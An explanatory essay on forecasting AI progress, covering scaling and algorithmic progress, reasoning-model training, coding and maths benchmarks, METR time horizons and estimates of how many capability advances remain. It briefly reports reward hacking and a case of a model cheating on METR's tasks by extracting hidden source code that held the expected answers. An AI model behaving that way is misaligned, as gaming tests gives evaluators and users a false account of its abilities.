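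Scoring cannot explain every sudden jump in ability. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. But the task is artificial, and anyone who knew the minimum could predict the jump. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother metrics remove some of the jumps but not all. In some experiments, only some training runs gain the ability, even though the runs differ only in their random starting point.

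An accountant needs every digit of a number to be right, so all-or-nothing marking can be the right measure of usefulness even where it is a poor one for forecasting. An advance may therefore be sudden for users even though the underlying scores improved gradually. This helps forecasters only if they know which underlying score to track, and it is much easier to choose one after the ability has arrived.

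### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT and GPT-4

GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given. Someone who typed a question might get a list of further questions instead of an answer, because many web pages follow one question with more. To get an answer, users had to write a prompt that the answer would naturally continue.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on examples of good responses written by people. Other people then compared several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a separate model to predict their preferences. Those predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this additional training. Raters found its answers more appropriate and more faithful to explicit instructions than GPT-3's. According to *Fundamentals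 of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), they generally preferred even a much smaller InstructGPT to the full GPT-3.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, applied the same general method to conversation and a newer model. Most of the public saw it as the breakthrough, but it was a more modest advance in ability, because GPT-3 could already do much of what people admired in it for those who knew how to write the prompt. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and OpenAI did not disclose its size or training compute.

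The idea of learning from human preferences was also several years old by then, but it may have been of little use with earlier models. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that such training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

### How much came from compute

If language modelling improved mainly through scale, its progress took few insights and a lot of spending. Several groups have tried to measure how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. They usually measure a better method by the compute it saves, so a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute counts as a twofold gain.

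In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to these results, assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective by a constant percentage every year. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction between 2014 and 2023, while the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold. The researchers attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and 5–40% to better methods. They estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress in methods.

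The team extrapolated the 22,000-fold saving from the yearly rate and never observed it directly. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also objects that laboratories with better methods may choose different amounts of compute, in which case a statistical fit cannot separate the effect of the methods from that of the compute. Ho has called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, because the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

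In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped its improved components for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change from the LSTM, they reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

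Their explanation is that some gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to the compute of 2023 gives the following account:

| Change | Compute saving at 2023 scale |
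|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| From OpenAI's scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes in the study | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. Much of the progress that had looked like a steady stream of new methods could have come from these two old ones, whose benefits increased as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who keep using one Transformer design but train it with more compute each year. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a plainer Transformer does not grow.

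The weak point is the extrapolation of the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs at scale, so LSTMs may also look worse than they would with more tuning. Observational data is little help in checking the result, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that there are too few suitable models to test whether gains depend on scale.

### Replies in 2026, and the problem of counting

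*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large compute budgets because those budgets were growing, and might have found others if compute had stayed scarce. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the emphasis on scale at the frontier. The compute behind the top models in its sample rose almost 5,000-fold, far more than the gains from shared methods or any company's private ones. It finds that methods matter much more for small models that reach a fixed score.

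Ho finds the dependence on scale plausible but does not want to rely too heavily on one paper. He points out that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods do not explain well. Better data might explain it. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really improvement in the training text.

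*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) tested this by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The combinations were trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Tests on such small models probably exaggerate the value of clean data, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on design, because much of it made very large training runs possible, and that benefit does not appear as a saving in compute.

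The number of breakthroughs between 2017 and 2023 varies accordingly. By Gundlach and colleagues' account, one insight was by far the most important, followed by the Chinchilla correction. If Millidge is right, much of the progress came from gradually cleaning and selecting text, which has no obvious unit to count. A list of abilities could count few-shot learning, following instructions and conversation separately, or group them all under language.

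None of these counts includes the growth in compute. The larger Transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the largest models of early 2024 took about 10²⁵, over 400,000 times as many. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a growth rate of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. At that rate, another increase of the same size would take about eight years, while the first took less than seven.

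## Reasoning and coding since 2022

The language models of 2022 wrote fluently but often failed at school arithmetic that took more than one step. By September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in a benchmark of research-level mathematics and could write large pieces of software almost unaided. Developers had kept spending more on pretraining, but had also learned to train models to reason at length before answering. A forecaster could count this training method as the latest breakthrough, although its two main ingredients, step-by-step prompting and reinforcement learning, were older.

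### Chain of thought

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it answers a question immediately, it has to complete all its reasoning before the answer's first token. Writing the steps down first lets the model do more computation, and each step can use the result of the one before. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*.

Suppose a school buys 15 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 48 pens. To find how many are left, a model that answers immediately has to multiply and subtract before writing anything, while a model that first writes "15 × 12 = 180" then only has to subtract 48 from a number already in the text.

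In 2022 researchers found that existing models would reason step by step if the prompt contained a few worked solutions, or just the sentence "Let's think step by step". *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding this sentence raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on a set of school word problems from 10.4% to 40.7%, with no further training. Anyone who had tested the model with an ordinary prompt would have underestimated what it could do.

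### Rewarding correct answers

OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before each answer, but published few details of the method. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

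The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method started from a pretrained model and used no reasoning written by people. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, each with its reasoning followed by a result. A program then gave each answer one reward for a correct result and another for following the required format, but did not grade the reasoning. To check results, the program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code against a set of tests.

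The training then compares the answers to each question with one another:

*Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

In a simplified example with four answers instead of 16, each answer earns one point for following the format and one for a correct result. If all four follow the format but only one is correct, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

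- Correct answer: (2 − 1.25) / 0.433 = 1.73
- Each wrong answer: (1 − 1.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

DeepSeek's procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. If three of the four answers were correct, each would score 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were correct or all four were wrong, the rewards would be identical and the model would learn nothing from comparing them, so it must already succeed some of the time.

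DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it gave the most common result from several attempts. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these habits. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers.

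R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did less well at tasks such as writing. To make the more polished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. There were about 800,000 of these answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

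Like OpenAI with InstructGPT, DeepSeek used a preference predictor to score helpfulness, which no simple rule can check. A model in training can learn to get higher scores from such a predictor without giving better answers, a problem known as *reward hacking*. DeepSeek therefore didn't use these predictors to reward reasoning, and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

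Other developers soon released reasoning models, and OpenAI made the technique part of its main product with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT line has since reached GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Programming suits this kind of training because tests can show whether code works. SWE-bench, a benchmark from October 2023, measures whether a model can change an open-source project's code to resolve a real bug report or feature request. A task counts as solved if the changed code passes the project's own tests. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

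In 2024 OpenAI had programmers select 500 tasks with clear descriptions and fair tests to form SWE-bench Verified. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on this version. The rise from 2% to 81% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the selected tasks are easier than the original set.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Once scores neared 80%, further gains might therefore reflect memorised solutions instead of better programming.

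An employer would also ask for more than code that passes the tests. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points to a follow-up study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed.

Progress in mathematics was faster. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on them and then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after launching it.

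### Time horizons

A saturated benchmark cannot measure further progress, and scores on its replacement are not comparable with scores on the original. METR tries to avoid these problems by measuring the difficulty of every task in the same unit, the time it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the two extremes. At one end are 66 simple steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, and at the other are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, had models attempt them too, and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve has this form:

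*Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)*

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and s sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and s is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one. Its chance reaches 95% only on tasks of about three minutes, and 99% on tasks of 36 seconds.

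Most of the horizons below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
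| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the tenfold rate, horizons double about every three and a half months. METR (2026) gave a slightly faster rate in January, when it enlarged its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

The estimates become unreliable for long time horizons because METR has few long tasks. To locate a model's 50% point, it needs some tasks that the model usually solves and others that it usually fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, counts only 19 software tasks in the set that take people longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the data could not rule out a much longer horizon, which is why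 the upper limit was 66 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts, so the result reflects the scoring rule as much as the model's ability.

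Two reanalyses of METR's time horizon trend reach different conclusions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

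*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 was below 30 minutes, so some of the apparent leap with o1, the first reasoning model, may be a product of the time-horizon scale.

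METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Whether reasoning training sped up progress

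The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model that best fit the results. Epoch can then compare old and new models even if they never took the same test. GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

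Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It noted that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* credits these models with the similar acceleration in time horizons.

The index cannot show what caused the break in the trend. The estimated date, April 2024, is five months before the o1 preview, although a break in a noisy trend is hard to date precisely. Developers were also spending more and improving their data at the time. Many of the benchmarks test mathematics, science or programming, where reasoning training helps most, so the index might have risen less if it had covered more kinds of work.

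DeepSeek's experiment gives clearer evidence of cause and effect, since R1-Zero differs from its base model only in the reinforcement learning. But it shows a large effect only on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't establish a large effect on AI progress in general.

If reasoning training did cause the acceleration, some of it may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount thirtyfold while raising the total by only 29%. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of training compute, another thirtyfold increase would multiply the total by more than 15.

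That slowdown is not yet visible. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch's estimate since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The change is larger at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research.

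Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The conclusion also depends on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

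### Whether it adds ability or draws it out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. R1-Zero's jump from 15.6% to 77.9% does not settle this, because both figures are for single attempts. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Training might only have made the model produce more often the solutions it already found occasionally.

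In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models cannot. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted the problems solved at least once. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Training had concentrated the models on solutions they could already find and reduced the variety of solutions they tried.

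Luck could explain some of the AIME results, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a program guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. But the pattern also held in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that training draws out existing ability. They rewarded a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must have had most of that ability already. Models from other families gained little or nothing from the same treatment, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about experiments on Qwen rather than a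 general finding about training.

On the other side, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the base model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and much smaller in mathematics, where it was already strong.

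*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile these results. Its experiments used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities when the training problems were slightly harder than those it had mastered, but added little when they were already easy or much too hard. Skills transferred to a type of problem only if the model had seen at least some problems of that type in pretraining.

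A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. Training it to succeed nine times out of ten is a practical advance in capability, even if the base model could already find the solution occasionally. For forecasts, however, it matters whether training adds new abilities or only draws out what pretraining supplied, because in the second case the gains will run out unless pretraining improves. Experiments so far suggest that reinforcement learning can build on pretraining step by step but cannot start from nothing.

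### Tasks that are easy to verify

Automatic checking also helps when the model is in use. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that an AI can write tests for a large software project and then keep revising its code until they pass. If it misunderstands something or makes a poor decision, a failed test usually reveals the mistake, so it can recover. Redwood estimates that in March 2026 the 50% horizon on such tasks, if they needed few new ideas, was between a month and several years. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas the author had expected it to be about four times.

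The estimate rests partly on the author's own trials. After one or two hours of human guidance, AI agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of human work on two software projects that would take people between three and 30 years. The code was low quality, and the agents tended to stop before attempting serious improvements. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised heavily, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, and they struggled to find good ideas and decide which to pursue.

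That research problem was easy to check, so verifiability cannot be the only limit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR found something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Results there are also easy to check, because success is measured by training time. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

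Critics had long objected that METR's main tasks were too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that all of them can be scored automatically, none involve other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR had rated its own tasks for messiness, and in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar for useful work. He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and harnesses rather than to the models.

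OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal data to estimate that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, so the increases may not reflect ability alone.

Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The gap is also widest when the required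 success rate is high. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks but could not reach 80% on much shorter ones.

Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates do not match the division between checkable and uncheckable work very well. Redwood considers infrastructure code easier to verify than most AI research, although testing it at full scale can be expensive.

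Judgement remains the models' clearest weakness. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because people have to judge the results.

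## Counting capabilities: one new one every three years

When Patel interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil in April 2025, Besiroglu counted three advances: game-playing, language, and reasoning with coding. He put their pace at about one every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of training compute. Patel had asked why AI would need decades more to do all remote work when, in two years, it had gone from ChatGPT to models that programmed better than Patel did. Erdil expected that around 2045 a system would be able to do literally everything a remote worker can, and Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier.

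The two rates describe the same past advances but lead to very different forecasts. Three more advances might take less than a decade if the pace depends on time, but if it depends on compute, the world may be unable to afford enough compute for three more for a long while.

### The advances on the list

Besiroglu dated the advances in game-playing, including Go, chess and Dota 2, to 2015–2020. Large language models then brought sophisticated language, followed by abstract reasoning, coding and perhaps mathematics, which he grouped together. As examples of competences that might still be missing, he suggested coherence over very long tasks, agency (the ability to pursue a goal independently), and the ability to understand text, images and sound together as well as a person does.

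Matthew Barnett, who worked with both men at Epoch AI and founded Mechanize with them, had made nearly the same count a month earlier, in a March 2025 podcast with Erdil about why their forecasts differed. Barnett reasoned that if only three or four domains were left, the pace of the previous ten years would put full automation 10 to 15 years away. Erdil objected that compute had grown by about nine orders of magnitude in those ten years, and that developers could not sustain such growth beyond the end of the decade. Barnett conceded that another nine orders would be a great deal, but asked whether agency alone might be worth a lot. The two lists of past advances are very similar, but they came from colleagues at one small institute, so they are weak evidence that other people would divide the record in the same way.

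### Three more advances by the calendar

At three years each, three more advances take nine years. Neither Besiroglu nor Erdil put a range around that figure. A simple way to add one is to assume that advances arrive at random, with the same chance of one in any month however long ago the last one came. The chance that all three have arrived within *t* years is then:

*Chance = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/3*

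Here x is the expected number of advances by that time. The three terms in the brackets, each multiplied by e^(−x), are the chances that none, exactly one or exactly two have arrived. After nine years x is 3, the brackets come to 8.5 and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so there is a 42% chance that at least one advance is still missing and a 58% chance that all three have arrived.

The chance passes 50% after eight years, in 2033. It is 5% after about two and a half years and 95% after 19, so the 90% range runs from late 2027 to early 2044. Besiroglu's date falls late in that range and Erdil's just outside it. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published the same month as the interview, Erdil gave the full automation of remote work about a 30% chance within ten years, compared with 65% from the formula. Both men were more cautious than their own count of capabilities over time would suggest,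 mainly because of compute.

### Three more advances by compute

Besiroglu told Patel that Epoch AI's analyses of energy supply and chip production left room for perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, data centres, power plants and chip factories would take up a sizable share of world output. Patel estimated that AI used only about 5% of the most advanced chip production in 2025, so there was still room to grow.

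Other estimates from the same group roughly agree. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, co-founder Jaime Sevilla expected compute to increase 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. Erdil mentioned training runs of around 10³⁰ operations by then. Ho and colleagues put the largest models of early 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. A year of fivefold growth would have raised that to 5 × 10²⁵, which is 4.3 orders of magnitude below Erdil's figure.

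If each advance takes three orders of magnitude of scaling, the remaining scaling allows one advance, or slightly more. The random-arrival model also works with orders of magnitude in place of years. It gives an 8% chance of three or more advances over three orders of magnitude, and a 15% chance over four. Erdil also gave Barnett a probability of about 15% that AI will match the human brain by the end of the decade, although he used a different method.

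Progress after that would depend on cheaper hardware. If compute grew by only 30% a year, it would take almost nine years to grow by an order of magnitude and 26 years to grow enough for a single advance. Erdil's article also projects slow growth. He estimates that in 20 years the world could spend $10 trillion a year on data centres and have enough chips for 10²⁶ operations per second, compared with 4 × 10²¹ for all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. That is an increase of 4.4 orders of magnitude, enough for one and a half advances. Training runs could grow faster than the total if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to them, but this would not add several more orders of magnitude.

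### How much three events can support

Three events are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if advances arrive at random and at a constant rate, three in ten years is compatible with a true average gap of about 1 to 16 years (95% confidence interval). The median time to three more advances would be three years with the shortest gap and 43 years with the longest.

A forecaster can build this uncertainty into the estimate by starting from the assumption that the true gap between advances is as likely to be one to ten years as ten to a hundred, and so on for every other factor of ten. The median time for the next three advances is then ten years, with a 90% range of 2.3 to 43 years. The median equals the time the last three took because, with nothing else to go on, the next three are equally likely to take more or less time than that.

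The dates suggest a slightly slower pace than Besiroglu's. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and OpenAI released the preview of o1 in September 2024, eight and a half years later. Three events have only two gaps between them, so the average gap was just over four years. This average is the same whether language arrived with GPT-3 in 2020 or with ChatGPT in 2022.

Besiroglu's time span and compute figure also don't match. He described the period as the past ten years, but he measured the nine or ten orders of magnitude from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which was about twelve and a half years old by then. If compute grows four- or fivefold a year, as 80,000 Hours and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimate, it increases by 7.5 to 8.7 orders in twelve and a half years, but only six or seven in ten years. Nine orders since AlexNet is therefore a little high but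 plausible, while ten would have required more than sixfold growth a year. "One every three years" and "one every three orders" describe the same record only if compute grows tenfold a year, faster than either estimate.

There are two ways to make the record consistent:

- Start from AlexNet, with three advances in nine orders and twelve and a half years. The gap becomes a little over four years, and the calendar estimate for three more advances moves from 2034 to late 2037.
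- Keep the ten years and reduce the compute to six or seven orders. Each advance then takes just over two orders, and the remaining scaling buys between one and two advances instead of one.

Anyone who starts from AlexNet also needs a reason to leave image recognition off the list.

The step from games to language doesn't fit the compute version well. DeepMind trained its 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, with more compute than OpenAI later used for GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, whereas GPT-3 could write essays, translate and produce code. The main difference was the training data. Language models had to grow a great deal before they became useful, but the largest training runs for games had already used enough compute to train them.

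### Whether compute brings the advances

The compute version matters only if compute causes the advances, rather than just rising alongside them. Besiroglu gave Patel several reasons to think it does. He said that algorithms in traditional software improve by about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware, and that progress in AI methods sped up when developers began to use much more compute. Important new methods tend to come from laboratories with many chips and rarely from universities. Several of these methods, including the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law, were ways of using compute better.

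Erdil added that a researcher ten or fifteen years earlier could not have guessed which innovations would matter, because nobody then had seen what abundant compute made possible. He had told Barnett that he expected agency to develop in a similar way. He thought training a GPT-6, 7 or 8 would probably not solve it, but more compute would let researchers run more experiments until they found a new method, which they would then scale up as they had with reasoning.

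Patel doubted that the correlation proved much, because OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute, which suggested that a clear plan could matter more. He also cited an informal survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI employee, who had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. They thought they would make about a third as much as usual. Erdil replied that a researcher with few chips still benefits from the discoveries others make with more. The survey therefore can't show how an entire industry would fare with a thirtieth of its compute, and nobody has run that experiment.

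A numerical example shows the size of the disagreement. It uses the record that starts from AlexNet and assumes that three advances are missing. It also assumes that compute grows fivefold a year until spring 2030, when it will have risen by 3.5 orders of magnitude, and by 30% a year after that.

| Share of past progress that came from growth in compute | Date of the third further advance |
|---|---|
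| None | 2037 |
| Half | 2043 |
| All | 2078 |

In the middle case, the pace hardly changes before 2030, and AI gains about 1.2 advances by then. After that, the half of progress that does not depend on compute still adds 0.12 advances a year, but the half that does depend on it falls from about 0.12 a year to 0.02. The remaining 1.8 advances take another 13 years.

The middle date lies between Besiroglu's and Erdil's, but that is partly luck, and neither of them described such a calculation. Erdil told Barnett that he saw no clear trend in agency to extend, so he relied on a rough guess about how much useful computation evolution might have needed to produce agency. That guess includes a long tail of cases in which even 10³⁰ operations are not enough. Evidence since then slightly favours the earlier dates in the table. Ho observed in 2026 that models had kept improving for a year without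 much growth in training compute.

### Whether the list has an end

Both versions of the forecast assume that about three competences are missing. Erdil doubted this in his conversation with Barnett. He pointed out that someone in 2010 could also have said that one or two problems were left, and would have been badly wrong. Researchers once called certain problems "AI-complete", meaning that a program that could solve one of them could solve everything. Barnett agreed that few people still find the idea useful.

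Erdil's explanation is that each gain exposes weaknesses that people had overlooked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used to give simple questions about what happens when someone stacks or moves objects as examples of what language models could not understand. The models became good at answering them, but this did not lead to the economic transformation one would expect from human-level competence, because other weaknesses were also holding the models back.

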